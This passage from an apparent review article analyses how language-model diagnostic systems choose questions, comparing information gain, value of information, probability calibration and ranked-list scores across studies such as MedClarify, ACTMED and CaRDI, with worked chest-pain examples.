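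| Stop at 90% confidence | 59% | 65% | 8.5, 6.5 | 7.84 |
| Value of information | 74% | 78% | 11.5, 8.0 | 9.07 |

The combined score covers ten animal games and one diagnosis, and subtracts a penalty for the questions asked. Choosing questions by value of information led to as many correct diagnoses as the fixed plan, with two fewer questions. It also used more questions in the animal games, where they helped.

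Dong and colleagues report that their method, without any tuning, matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The comparison is demanding because they tried several settings for the alternatives and picked the best afterwards. However, their tables show a simpler method scoring higher in at least four conditions, though two of the gaps are small. For example, with GPT-4.1 and a cost of 0.01, an agent that asked up to 20 questions every time scored 14.40, compared with 14.14 for value of information.

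The larger failures came when questions were expensive. These are the combined scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Cost per question | Value of information | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

At a cost of 0.20, asking nothing was the best alternative. An agent with accurate probabilities should never expect to do worse than that, so this one must have overestimated the value of its questions. One possible reason is that the model estimates its probabilities afresh for each imagined answer, without Bayes' rule, so they may not average back to the prior. If they don't, even a useless question can seem valuable. Dong and colleagues also found that the model's probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals.

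The size of the advantage is also uncertain. The largest lead they report is 1.36, at a cost of 0.05, but another of their tables shows a lead of 0.26 for the same model, task and cost (4.05 for value of information and 3.79 for the best alternative).

These experiments show that value of information can help an agent decide when to stop asking. They provide less evidence about which question to ask when some mistakes are worse than others, because every correct diagnosis was worth 10 and every wrong one nothing. In the diagnosis game, ranking questions by value was therefore the same as ranking them by how much they were expected to reduce the probability of error. Dong and colleagues also didn't compare their method with one that chose questions by information gain.

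Other researchers have taken both approaches with agents that use software tools. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* scores questions by the expected value of perfect information, minus a penalty for repetition, and reports 7–39% higher coverage on ambiguous tasks. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* instead trains agents by rewarding questions that reduce uncertainty about the user's goal.

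*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) describes Ask2Decide, a benchmark that checks whether an agent asked for what its decision needed. Each task is an optimisation problem in which some facts are known only to a person the agent can question. A solver calculates how much worse the agent's plan could be if a fact stayed unknown. The benchmark also includes control cases in which the hidden fact makes no difference to the plan, so an agent gets no credit for asking about everything.

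## Can a list of suspected diseases be treated as a probability distribution?

Whether a doctor scores questions by the information they give or by the costs they save, the calculation starts from a list of diseases with a probability beside each. It assumes three things about the list:

1. The diseases are exclusive, so no patient has two of them.
2. The list is complete, so no patient has a disease that isn't on it.
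3. The probabilities mean what they say. Of the patients with a 0.30 probability of muscle strain, about 30% have one, and answers change the probabilities as Bayes' rule requires.

The chest-pain example meets all three conditions because it is invented. A real list of suspected diseases, which clinicians call a differential diagnosis, may meet none of them.

### Diseases missing from the list

A disease that isn't on the list has a probability of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies that zero by a likelihood, so no answer can raise it, and a question's expected information gain doesn't include any value from detecting that disease.

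Suppose the doctor can ask whether the pain has a tearing quality and spreads to the back. In this invented example, 5% of patients with any of the four listed diseases would say yes, as would 80% of those with a tear in the aorta, the main artery leaving the heart. With the original list, the question has an expected information gain of zero, because a yes is equally likely under all four diseases and so neither answer would change their probabilities. If the doctor adds a torn aorta with a probability of 0.02 and scales the others down so that the total remains 1, the expected gain is 0.052 bits. A yes would then raise the probability of a tear from 0.02 to 0.25.

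Adding "something else" as a fifth hypothesis only partly solves this. The doctor would need to know how often patients in that group answer yes, which depends on what they have.

*MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026) presents a language-model system, also called MedClarify, that deliberately looks for diseases missing from its list. At each turn, the model lists five diagnoses and writes five possible questions. Four of these compare the leading diagnosis with one of the others, and the fifth explores diseases outside the list. To score a question, the program prompts the model to assume a yes and then a no, and to write a new list for each. These lists can include new diseases, so a question can score higher for adding them.

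One test case was a 50-year-old man with severe lower chest pain caused by acute pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas. A simpler questioner asked mostly about the heart, lungs and chest wall, and diagnosed acute coronary syndrome. MedClarify also asked about vomiting and alcohol, and reached the right diagnosis.

A disease added to the list late needs a prior. MedClarify gives it the average of the probabilities already on the list, so that it isn't penalised for being added late. In the chest-pain example the average is 0.25, which becomes 0.20 when the five probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. If the added disease were a torn aorta, it would rank above acute coronary syndrome, which would fall from 0.15 to 0.12. This prior depends on the length of the list and ignores how rare the disease is.

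Probabilities that add up to 1 can also make a poor list look complete. *DDX-TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for diagnostic models that read images as well as text, scales the probabilities of each model's four candidate diagnoses so that they total 1. Several models gave a substantial part of the probability to diagnoses that were clinically unacceptable or matched nothing in the reference answers, even when the list included a plausible diagnosis.

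### Patients with two diseases

Some people with reflux also have heart disease. If a list allows only one disease per patient, any evidence for reflux counts against acute coronary syndrome. When the patient says that meals make the pain worse, the probability of reflux rises from 0.50 to 0.80 and that of acute coronary syndrome falls from 0.15 to 0.06. If the two diseases occurred independently and only reflux affected the answer, the probability of acute coronary syndrome would stay at 0.15, and the doctor would be wrong to find the answer reassuring about the heart.

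Suppose further tests prove that the patient has both diseases. Each now has a probability of 1, but in a list that must add up to 1, each gets 0.50. The list's entropy is 1 bit, although the doctor has no doubt left. MedClarify stops early only if the leading diagnosis passes 0.97 or is more than 0.85 ahead of the next, so with this patient it would keep asking questions until it reached its limit of ten. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their test cases may not reflect patients with several conditions.

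An exact calculation would need a separate hypothesis for every combination of diseases. Four diseases have 16 combinations, including the one where the patient has none of them, and twenty have more than a million.

ACTMED, the system Ruhrberg Estévez, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) present in *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection*, avoids the combinations by treating each disease as its own yes/no question. A patient can then have a high probability of two diseases at once. But it isn't obvious how to choose one test for several diseases. Adding the separate gains would count some information more than once when the diseases exclude each other. For the question about meals, the separate gains are 0.278 bits for reflux, 0.117 for muscle strain, 0.049 for acute coronary syndrome and 0.015 for pulmonary embolism. They total about 0.46 bits, but the question's expected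 gain about which disease the patient has is only 0.278 bits. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues tested ACTMED on one disease at a time and left patients with several diseases for future work.

### Splitting one disease into two

Reflux damages the lining of the oesophagus in some patients and leaves no visible damage in others. If the doctor lists these as two diseases with a probability of 0.25 each, the entropy rises from 1.648 to 2.148 bits. By Shannon's grouping rule, the increase is the 1 bit of uncertainty between the two forms multiplied by the 0.50 probability that the patient has reflux. Muscle strain, at 0.30, also becomes the leading diagnosis, even though nothing about the patient has changed.

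The split can also change which question looks best. Suppose one question perfectly separates the two forms of reflux, while patients with any other disease are equally likely to say yes or no. Its expected gain was zero with the original list. After the split it is 0.5 bits, more than the 0.286 bits from a test that settles whether the patient has a pulmonary embolism. If both forms of reflux call for the same treatment, the answer would not help the doctor choose a treatment.

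MedClarify could easily have this problem, because it tells its model to name specific diseases, such as sickle cell disease, instead of broader ones, such as haemolytic anaemia. Wong and colleagues therefore try to make distinctions between related diseases count for less. Their score for a question is

0.5 × information gain + 0.35 × difference + 0.15 × spread.

The difference term compares the diagnoses listed after a yes with those listed after a no. MedClarify looks up each disease's chapter in the International Classification of Diseases, which groups diseases mostly by the part of the body they affect. A language model estimated in advance how similar each pair of chapters is, on a scale from 0 to 1. The program pairs every disease on one list with every disease on the other, averages their chapters' similarity, and subtracts that average from 1. The spread term favours questions that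 would leave a broad range of diagnoses open, to encourage exploration.

Wong and colleagues describe this as extending entropy so that related diseases add less uncertainty, but the formula does not change the entropy term. Splitting reflux would still add half a bit. The difference term can only offset this by raising the scores of other questions. The term also ignores the probabilities, so if the same five diseases appear on both lists, its value is the same whether the answer would reverse their order or change nothing.

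The entropy formula could instead discount similar diseases. Each disease's surprisal would be calculated from the summed probabilities of all the diseases, each weighted by its similarity to that disease. Suppose the two forms of reflux each have a probability of 0.25 and a similarity of 0.8 to each other, and the other diseases are unrelated. Each form's surprisal is then −log₂ (0.25 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 1.152 bits instead of 2. Splitting reflux into the two forms adds only 0.076 bits of entropy, which is the most a question can gain by separating them.

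Someone would still have to decide how similar each pair of diseases is, and a disease's chapter is a poor guide to how doctors should treat it. Acute coronary syndrome and pulmonary embolism are both in the chapter on the circulatory system, but they need different treatments.

MedClarify's information gain also gives a yes and a no equal weight, however likely each is, which can penalise questions about unlikely diseases. In an earlier example, 60% of patients with a pulmonary embolism and 10% of other patients would say yes to a question. A yes would raise the entropy from 1.648 to 1.884 bits and a no would lower it to 1.557. Since only one patient in eight would say yes, the expected gain is 0.0495 bits. With equal weights it is −0.073 bits, so the question scores lower than one that gives no information.

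### How much MedClarify helps

Wong and colleagues tested MedClarify on 469 cases, using Llama 3.3 70B. The cases came from a picture quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (170, without the pictures), the MediQ benchmark (129) and MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions (170). The researchers hid everything about each patient except basic details and the main symptom, and let the system ask a simulated patient up to ten questions. The table gives the top-1 accuracy, the share of cases in which the first diagnosis on the list was right:

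| Method | Journal quiz | MediQ | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 8.7% | 26.0% | 15.2% |
| Ordinary questioner | 28.0% | 41.2% | 44.3% |
| MedClarify | 36.1% | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| No questions, but the full case | 36.8% | 50.4% | 49.9% |

Averaged over the three sets, MedClarify was 26.9 percentage points more accurate than a single-shot answer from the same incomplete case, and 5.7 points more accurate than the ordinary questioner, which used the same model but didn't calculate the value of its questions. Most of the 26.9-point gain therefore came from asking questions rather than from calculating their value.

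The right diagnosis also tended to be higher on MedClarify's lists. Its mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the right diagnosis's position) was 0.08 higher than the ordinary questioner's for the journal quiz and 0.05 higher for each of the other sets. MedClarify also asked slightly fewer questions, 8.96 per case against 9.81.

It is hard to tell from these results whether allowing for related diseases helped. Wong and colleagues found that plain entropy worked less well than their full score, but the plain version also lacked the Bayesian update that MedClarify makes after each answer. They also found that changing the weights of the score's three terms made little difference. The advantage may be smaller with stronger models, since it was only 2.3 points on MediQ with GPT-5.1, or about three cases.

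### When beliefs don't average back to the prior

Even a complete list of mutually exclusive diseases can be misleading if its probabilities are incoherent. MedClarify and ACTMED, like Dong and colleagues' agents, get new probabilities from a language model for each hypothetical answer, and these may not average back to the prior.

If the updated probabilities did average back to the original ones, the expected fall in entropy would equal the expected relative entropy. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues prefer relative entropy, arguing that the fall in entropy can favour tests that reinforce a confident but mistaken belief. In their example, a patient has a 0.1 probability of a disease. An informative test might raise this to 0.6, while an uninformative one would leave it at 0.1. Moving to 0.6 increases the entropy, so the uninformative test looks better when tests are judged by the fall in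 entropy.

This example covers only one result of the informative test. If beliefs are coherent and the test raises the probability to 0.6 for 15% of such patients, it must lower the probability to about 0.012 for the rest. The test's expected fall in entropy is then 0.245 bits, compared with zero for the uninformative test. The two measures can rank the tests differently only if the beliefs are incoherent.

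Suppose a model's prior is again 0.1, and each of two tests has two equally likely results:

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Posteriors | 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.05 and 0.25 |
| Average posterior | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Expected fall in entropy (bits) | 0.183 | −0.080 |
| Expected relative entropy (bits) | 0.024 | 0.079 |

Test A leads to the same posterior whatever the result, so there is no point in running it. The fall in entropy favours it anyway, because 0.05 is closer to certainty than 0.1. Relative entropy favours test B.

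For a single disease, the gap between the two measures is

relative entropy − fall in entropy = (average posterior − prior) × log₂ ((1 − prior) ÷ prior).

The logarithm is 3.17 when the prior is 0.1. The average posterior is 0.05 too low for test A and 0.05 too high for test B, so the measures differ by about 0.16 bits for each test, in opposite directions. For any disease with a probability below one half, the fall in entropy is larger if a model's probabilities drift down and smaller if they drift up.

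Relative entropy only reduces this problem, because it still gives the pointless test A a positive score. Comparing each posterior with the average posterior, rather than the prior, would score test A at zero and test B at 0.061 bits.

ACTMED's probabilities could easily be biased. For each test, a language model generates ten possible results and then estimates how likely the disease would be after each one. The prompt specifies varied results, including outliers. If the model produces more abnormal results than such patients really have, the average posterior will be too high.

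Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues compared the two measures on three sets of patients, allowing three tests per patient. The table shows the percentage of correct diagnoses, averaged over five runs:

| Disease (patients) | GPT-4o-mini, relative entropy | GPT-4o-mini, fall in entropy | GPT-4o, relative entropy | GPT-4o, fall in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes (768) | 59.3 | 57.2 | 68.2 | 67.3 |
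| Chronic kidney disease (157) | 99.2 | 97.2 | 99.9 | 99.4 |
| Hepatitis C (112) | 82.5 | 77.0 | 83.9 | 77.0 |

Relative entropy did better in all six comparisons, but the difference was large only for hepatitis C, where it was six to eight patients. For diabetes, it was no larger than the usual variation between runs. Incoherent beliefs may not be the whole explanation, because with only ten made-up results, the average posterior could differ from the prior by chance. The article's pseudocode also reverses the roles of prior and posterior in relative entropy, so it isn't clear which measure the program used.

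### How coherent are language models?

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven recent models on probabilities that should average out in the same way. One type of problem concerned a pump with one of three possible faults. In separate conversations, each model estimated the probability that the pump would fail within 30 days, the probability of each fault, and the probability of failure given each fault. The overall probability of failure should equal the average of the probabilities of failure given each fault, weighted by the probabilities of the faults.

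The gap between the prior and the average posterior averaged less than two percentage points across all the problems for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger gaps, equivalent to roughly seven to nine points for a probability near 50%, and these remained when Potash reworded the questions. Models that reasoned for longer weren't more consistent. In every model, the least consistent answers were also much further from the truth, so a diagnostic program could treat a large gap as a warning.

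A model's probabilities can also be more coherent when it gives them all in one conversation. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models for related forecasts in separate conversations, and the answers usually broke basic rules of probability in more than half of the scenarios. When the models gave all the forecasts in one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one of 30. MedClarify and ACTMED query the model separately for each hypothetical answer, which may make their probabilities less coherent.

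Filbry and colleagues also tested how well models update their beliefs. Without reasoning, the models departed widely from Bayes' rule. With reasoning, some calculated nearly exact posteriors in an invented protein-identification task that supplied all the probabilities they needed. Filbry and colleagues conclude that reasoning models may no longer need strict procedures such as BED-LLM's. However, a doctor's notes don't supply these probabilities, and a model can follow Bayes' rule exactly while starting from the wrong ones.

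### Are the probabilities right?

Probabilities are well calibrated if diagnoses with a stated probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, after grouping predictions by confidence. In its test, MedClarify had an error of 0.16, compared with 0.37 for the ordinary questioner.

Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, found much larger errors. They gave models 1,050 cases, one finding at a time, with ten possible diagnoses that always included the right one. The models could answer at any point or wait for more evidence. The researchers compared the calibration of seven models with and without extended reasoning. The error was between 0.31 and 0.78 without reasoning and between 0.40 and 0.90 with it, and it rose for all seven models. All seven were open-weight models, such as Qwen3 and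 DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the strongest models may do better.

Much of the problem was that models answered too soon. Models that waited until the evidence was sufficient gave the right diagnosis an average probability of 0.70 to 0.86. When Feng and colleagues rearranged the early findings, the outcome changed in 29% to 53% of cases. Under Bayes' rule, the same findings lead to the same posterior in any order. But when models waited for sufficient evidence in both versions, their probabilities were similar, so the order seems to have affected their decisions more than their final probabilities.

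Wong and colleagues argue that MedClarify needs only a meaningful ranking of the diagnoses, not well-calibrated probabilities. But information gain depends on the probabilities themselves. With the chest-pain prior, asking about meals has a higher expected gain than pressing on the chest. If the probabilities were 0.48 for reflux, 0.47 for muscle strain, 0.03 for acute coronary syndrome and 0.02 for pulmonary embolism, the ranking would be the same, but pressing on the chest would have the higher expected gain, at 0.287 bits compared with 0.278 for asking about meals.

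Rankings may still be safer to show a doctor. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a diagnostic system for clinics with few resources. The system has a calibration error of 0.275 and is least reliable for critical conditions. It lists diagnoses in order, each with a severity label, because people would read a number beside a diagnosis as its probability.

A single probability also can't show why a model is unsure. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes a patient whose symptoms fit several diseases from one whose case is too unfamiliar for the model to handle reliably. The first patient needs more tests, and the second needs a doctor to take over. If the two patients' disease lists have the same probabilities, they have the same entropy.

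### Taking the probabilities from a knowledge graph

*MedKGI* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) relies less on the language model's own probabilities. The model still proposes the diseases, but the system then looks them up in a knowledge graph, a database of which symptoms go with which diseases. It calculates the information gain of asking about each linked symptom and chooses among those with the highest gains.

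The graph records which symptoms are linked to a disease, but not how often patients with the disease have them. MedKGI therefore assumes that every symptom linked to a disease is equally likely, with a probability of 1 divided by the number of linked symptoms. If one disease has 5 linked symptoms and another has 20, a symptom they share has a probability of 0.20 under the first and 0.05 under the second. Finding that symptom then multiplies the odds of the first disease relative to the second by four, only because the graph lists fewer symptoms for the first.

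The priors aren't measured frequencies either. A program trained on medical text sets them by scoring how similar each disease's name is to the names of the patient's symptoms. MedKGI also uses the confirmed symptoms twice, first to set the prior and then to update it. Its probabilities can be badly wrong even when its calculations follow Bayes' rule exactly.

Even so, the scores were useful. Wang and colleagues tested MedKGI with a small model, Qwen3 8B, on simulated patients based on MedQA cases. It diagnosed 69.8% correctly in an average of 9.1 rounds of dialogue. Asking instead about the symptoms with the most links in the graph reduced accuracy to 47.2%, and asking about symptoms at random reduced it to 31.1%. Accuracy was highest with five candidate diseases and fell with longer lists, which Wang and colleagues attribute to noise from less relevant diseases. A longer list is less likely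 to omit the right disease, but with probabilities this crude, the extra candidates can still reduce accuracy overall.

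## Why can less uncertainty leave a worse ranked list of diagnoses?

A diagnostic program usually ends by giving the doctor a list of diseases ranked from most to least likely. *Towards Trustworthy Automatic Diagnosis Systems by Emulating Doctors' Reasoning* (Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues) explains that a patient's answers are often not enough to settle on one disease, so the doctor uses the list to decide which examinations and tests to do next. A severe disease can belong on the list even if it is unlikely, because the doctor will want to rule it out.

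Entropy doesn't depend on the order of the diseases, as Benish's reordering example showed. If reflux and pulmonary embolism swapped probabilities, the entropy would stay the same, but the list would begin with pulmonary embolism. If the list had room for only three diseases, reflux would drop off.

### How to score a ranked list

Researchers commonly use these scores:

- Top-k accuracy is the share of cases in which the true disease is among the first k on the list. Top-1 accuracy counts only first place.
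- Mean reciprocal rank gives partial credit for lower places, such as 0.5 for second and 0.25 for fourth.
- List agreement, or F1, compares the list with a reference list. Precision is the share of the listed diseases that are also on the reference list, and recall is the share of the reference list that the program included. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).
- Severe omission is the share of cases in which the list lacks at least one severe disease from the reference list.

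Top-1 and top-k accuracy can differ widely. In *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023), a language model included the right diagnosis in 59% of its lists but put it first in only 29%.

Scores based on the true disease can also conflict with scores based on a reference list. Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *DDXPlus*, present a dataset of about 1.3 million simulated patients with coughs, sore throats or breathing problems, covering 49 diseases. Each patient has a true disease, from which the simulation generated the symptoms, and a reference list that a commercial diagnostic program produced from all those symptoms at once. One patient is a 79-year-old woman with chest pain, whose true disease is a collapsed lung. Her reference list is:

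| Position | Disease | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstable angina | 0.262 |
| 2 | Stable angina | 0.201 |
| 3 | Possible heart attack | 0.160 |
| 4 | Reflux | 0.145 |
| 5 | Inflammation around the heart | 0.091 |
| 6 | Atrial fibrillation | 0.082 |
| 7 | Collapsed lung | 0.060 |

A program that listed only a collapsed lung would have a perfect reciprocal rank of 1, but its F1 would be 0.25 because it left out six of the seven diseases on the reference list. A program that copied that list would have an F1 of 1 and a reciprocal rank of 1/7. A doctor who reviewed the case wrote that someone aiming only for the true disease would miss key questions, since a woman of that age whose chest pain gets worse with exertion needs a thorough check for heart disease.

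*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) recommends judging a list by the information available at the time, and not marking down a defensible list only because the eventual diagnosis wasn't ranked first. It gives its lowest mark for missing a dangerous disease despite evidence for it. By that standard, the woman's reference list could be good even though its first six diseases are all wrong.

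### The most informative question may not improve the list most

Suppose the doctor with the chest-pain prior can get a perfect answer to one question, and then ranks the four diseases by their posterior probabilities. The table shows the chance that the true disease will be in each part of the list:

| Question | Expected information gain | First | In the top two | In the top three | Expected reciprocal rank |
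|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.713 |
| Is it reflux? | 1 bit | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.892 |
| Is it one of the two dangerous causes? | 0.722 bits | 0.65 | 1 | 1 | 0.825 |
| Is it pulmonary embolism? | 0.286 bits | 0.55 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.750 |

Each of the three questions leaves at most three diseases possible, so the true disease is certain to be in the top three. A doctor who scored the questions only on that would have no reason to prefer the one about reflux, even though its information gain is three and a half times that of the one about pulmonary embolism. For a list of two, the best question is whether the cause is dangerous, because either answer leaves exactly two diseases, while a no to reflux leaves three.

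With noisy answers, the order can reverse completely. Consider again a question that 60% of patients with a pulmonary embolism and 10% of other patients would answer yes to:

| Question | Expected information gain | First | In the top three | Expected reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do meals make the pain worse? | 0.278 bits | 0.64 | 0.950 | 0.786 |
| Does pressing on the chest bring on the pain? | 0.238 bits | 0.66 | 0.950 | 0.798 |
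| The question about pulmonary embolism | 0.049 bits | 0.50 | 0.965 | 0.714 |

Pulmonary embolism stays in fourth place whatever the patient says about meals or pressing, so neither question can change the top three diseases. A yes to the last question would move pulmonary embolism above acute coronary syndrome. That question is the only one of the three that improves top-three accuracy, even though it is the least informative.

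As with the value of information, no question can lower the list's expected top-k accuracy or reciprocal rank if the doctor's beliefs are coherent. But a single answer can still mislead, and a doctor who asks a question with a high information gain may pass up one that would have improved the list more.

Agreement with a reference list can fall when uncertainty falls. Suppose the reference list for the chest-pain patient contains all four diseases, because all four fit the symptoms. A doctor who starts with the same four has an F1 of 1. If a perfect test then shows that the patient has reflux and the doctor crosses off the other three, the F1 falls to 0.4, even though the doctor now has the right diagnosis and no uncertainty.

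### Choosing questions to reduce a clinical loss

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction*, designed a program called CaRDI that chooses questions for their effect on the final list. It uses a loss with two equal parts:

loss = ½ × (1 if the leading diagnosis is wrong, otherwise 0) + ½ × omitted share

The omitted share is the fraction of the reference list's total weight that the program's list leaves out, with severe diseases counting double. If the chest-pain prior were the reference list, the weights would be 0.50 for reflux, 0.30 for muscle strain, 0.30 for acute coronary syndrome (twice 0.15) and 0.10 for pulmonary embolism (twice 0.05), totaling 1.20. A list with only reflux and muscle strain would omit 0.40 ÷ 1.20, or a third. If the patient had reflux, the loss would be 0.167. Adding acute coronary syndrome to the list would cut the loss to 0.042 without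 changing the leading diagnosis.

The program can't know the true loss during a conversation, so it estimates it:

1. It keeps two sets of probabilities, both learned from 100,000 simulated patients. The diagnostic probabilities come from the patients' true diseases and determine the leading diagnosis. The safety probabilities come from the reference lists.
2. Its list contains the leading diagnosis and every disease whose safety probability is above a threshold.
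3. It uses both sets of probabilities to estimate the loss if it stopped now, then adds a margin based on its past errors in 441 other cases. The margin should make the estimate at least as high as the true loss in 90% of cases at any given turn.
4. It simulates possible answers up to two questions ahead, charges 0.02 for each question, and then either asks or stops, whichever has the lower expected total.

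Bayes' rule updates both sets of probabilities after each answer. A language model also contributes to the starting diagnostic probabilities, but its weight is only 2%, so changing the model made almost no difference to CaRDI's results.

Zhou and colleagues tested CaRDI on 490 DDXPlus patients. Each program began with the patient's age, sex and one symptom or other finding, and most could ask up to ten questions. These are some of the results with the model Qwen3-4B:

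| Method | Top-1 | Top-3 | List agreement (F1) | Loss | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 32.9% | 56.7% | 0.391 | 0.543 | 0 |
| Uncertainty of Thoughts | 65.1% | 90.6% | 0.330 | 0.478 | 5.4 |
| ACTMED | 85.1% | 91.6% | 0.360 | 0.396 | 6.2 |
| BED-LLM | 87.4% | 89.2% | 0.279 | 0.442 | 4.0 |
| CaRDI | 96.1% | 99.3% | 0.625 | 0.060 | 3.6 |

BED-LLM, which chooses questions by expected information gain, raised top-1 accuracy from 32.9% to 87.4%. But its lists agreed less with the reference lists than lists made without asking any questions. Its loss still fell because it made far fewer wrong diagnoses. The omitted share, which can be calculated from the loss and top-1 accuracy, rose from about 41% to 76%.

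BED-LLM ranked the right disease first for 109 more patients than Uncertainty of Thoughts did, but Uncertainty of Thoughts had it in the top three for seven more. When BED-LLM's first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was second or third for only 9 of 62 patients, compared with 125 of 171 for Uncertainty of Thoughts. This is probably because Zhou and colleagues' version of BED-LLM stops when a single hypothesis remains.

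The results for severe diseases show the same split. Among the 115 patients with a severe disease, BED-LLM's leading diagnosis was wrong for 8.7%, the second-lowest rate after CaRDI's 4.0%. Yet BED-LLM had the lowest score of any method for including the right severe diseases in the list and leaving out the others.

### How much of CaRDI's advantage comes from longer lists?

CaRDI's lists contained 15.2 diseases on average, compared with 3.8 for ACTMED. The loss has no penalty for length, so a program can lower it just by listing more diseases. If BED-LLM had kept the same leading diagnoses and listed the rest of the 49 diseases after them, the list would have been useless to a doctor, but its loss would have been about 0.063, almost as low as CaRDI's 0.060.

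Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the longer lists account for much of the difference. When they cut every list to three diseases, CaRDI's loss was only about 13% lower than ACTMED's, and the improvement came from naming the right disease first more often. *SymptomAI* (2026) avoids this problem by having clinicians write five candidate diagnoses for each patient, even when they aren't confident.

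The comparison has other weaknesses. CaRDI learned from the same kind of reference list that was used to judge it. Zhou and colleagues had to adapt the other programs to DDXPlus, and they compared one run of each with an average of five runs of CaRDI. The patients were simulated and answered from a complete record, so nobody misremembered a symptom or misunderstood a question. The dataset's severity levels determined which diseases counted double, and nobody checked whether missing one of those diseases would be twice as bad for a patient.

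### Replacing entropy and keeping everything else

A better test of the question-choosing rule is Zhou and colleagues' comparison of CaRDI with a version that plans to reduce entropy instead of loss. Both versions use the same probabilities and search settings. The figures are for Llama 3.1 8B:

| | Planning to reduce entropy | Planning to reduce loss |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.075 | 0.059 |
| Patients with a severe disease omitted | 39.0% | 29.9% |
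| Top-1 accuracy | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| List agreement (F1) | 0.629 | 0.623 |
| Questions | 3.95 | 3.58 |

Planning questions to reduce the loss lowered it by about a fifth and took slightly fewer questions. Fewer lists omitted a severe disease. Top-1 accuracy, which counts only the leading diagnosis, hardly changed. Although the lists were long, three in ten patients still had one that omitted a severe disease found on the reference list.

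The version that used entropy had slightly better list agreement, so aiming to reduce entropy can't by itself explain BED-LLM's F1 of 0.279. A planner that used entropy reached 0.629 with CaRDI's rule for building the list.

The two versions could stop at different times, so Zhou and colleagues also compared them after a single question, using 980 other patients and lists of five diseases. The planners' first questions differed for 61% of patients. Average entropy after the answer was almost identical, but planning to reduce the loss raised top-1 accuracy by 3.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 4.5) and lowered the loss by 0.019. The accuracy gain was largest, at 6.8 points, for the third of patients whose diagnosis was most uncertain at the start.

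In one of these cases, a patient with a cough had viral pharyngitis, a throat infection. The planner that used entropy selected a question about pain. The patient said yes, which lowered the entropy from 0.718 to 0.624, out of a maximum of 1, but put an upper respiratory tract infection first on the list. The planner that used the loss selected a question about increased sweating. The patient said no, and the entropy rose slightly, to 0.723, but viral pharyngitis was now first.

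This example shows that the answer that lowers entropy more can leave the wrong disease at the top. It doesn't show how often this happens, because Zhou and colleagues picked it as an illustration. The mistake is also mild, since viral pharyngitis is itself an upper respiratory tract infection, but top-1 accuracy counts it as completely wrong. *H-DDx* (2025) proposes scoring lists with a hierarchy of diseases, so that near misses like this can earn some credit.

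Counting severe diseases double in "clinical risk" planning made little difference. When Zhou and colleagues weighted every disease equally, 30.7% of patients had a severe omission instead of 29.9%, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the improvement over entropy therefore seems to come from planning for which diseases will be on the list.

### When the rule that builds the list is at fault

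A program can ask good questions and still build a poor list from the answers. Zhou and colleagues tested this by holding the questions, answers and leading diagnosis fixed while changing how CaRDI filled the other four places on a list of five. With Qwen3-4B, the omitted share was 0.615 when those places were filled by diagnostic probability. Doubling the scores of severe diseases before filling them reduced it only to 0.591. Using the safety probabilities instead reduced it to 0.403, about a third lower than with diagnostic probability.

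They also removed the safety probabilities from the whole program. List agreement fell from 0.623 to 0.320, about the same as for Uncertainty of Thoughts, while top-1 accuracy fell by only one point.

Fansi Tchango and colleagues' earlier test on DDXPlus points the same way. It included BED, a 2021 program that greedily asks the question with the highest expected information gain. BED named the right disease first for 99.5% of patients after an average of only 5.5 questions, but its list agreement was 31.0%. Four other programs learned either to predict the true disease or to reproduce the reference list:

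| Program | Top-1 after learning the true disease | List agreement | Top-1 after learning the reference list | List agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AARLC | 99.2% | 31.3% | 75.4% | 78.2% |
| BASD | 97.2% | 31.3% | 67.7% | 83.7% |
| Diaformer | 91.8% | 30.4% | 73.6% | 83.3% |
| CASANDE | 98.8% | 30.8% | 69.7% | 94.2% |

The programs trained to predict the true disease agreed with the reference lists about as poorly as BED did, although they chose their questions in different ways. The clearest comparison is between two versions of BASD, one trained to predict the true disease and the other trained on the reference lists. Both asked about 18 questions and uncovered 88% of the patient's symptoms and relevant history, so they had similar evidence, but only the version trained on the reference lists produced lists similar to them.

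In their paper on the dataset, Fansi Tchango and colleagues found that AARLC and BASD produced lists with a precision of about 99% and a recall of about 22% when the goal was to find the true disease. Almost every disease on these lists was also on the reference list, but most of the diseases on the reference list were missing.

A low F1 on this dataset can mean that a program dropped diseases a doctor should still consider, or that it correctly ruled them out. These programs were correct about 97% to 99% of the time, so there was little reason for them to list other diseases. The reference lists put the true disease first for only a little over 70% of patients, so the simulated patients seem easier to diagnose than those lists suggest.

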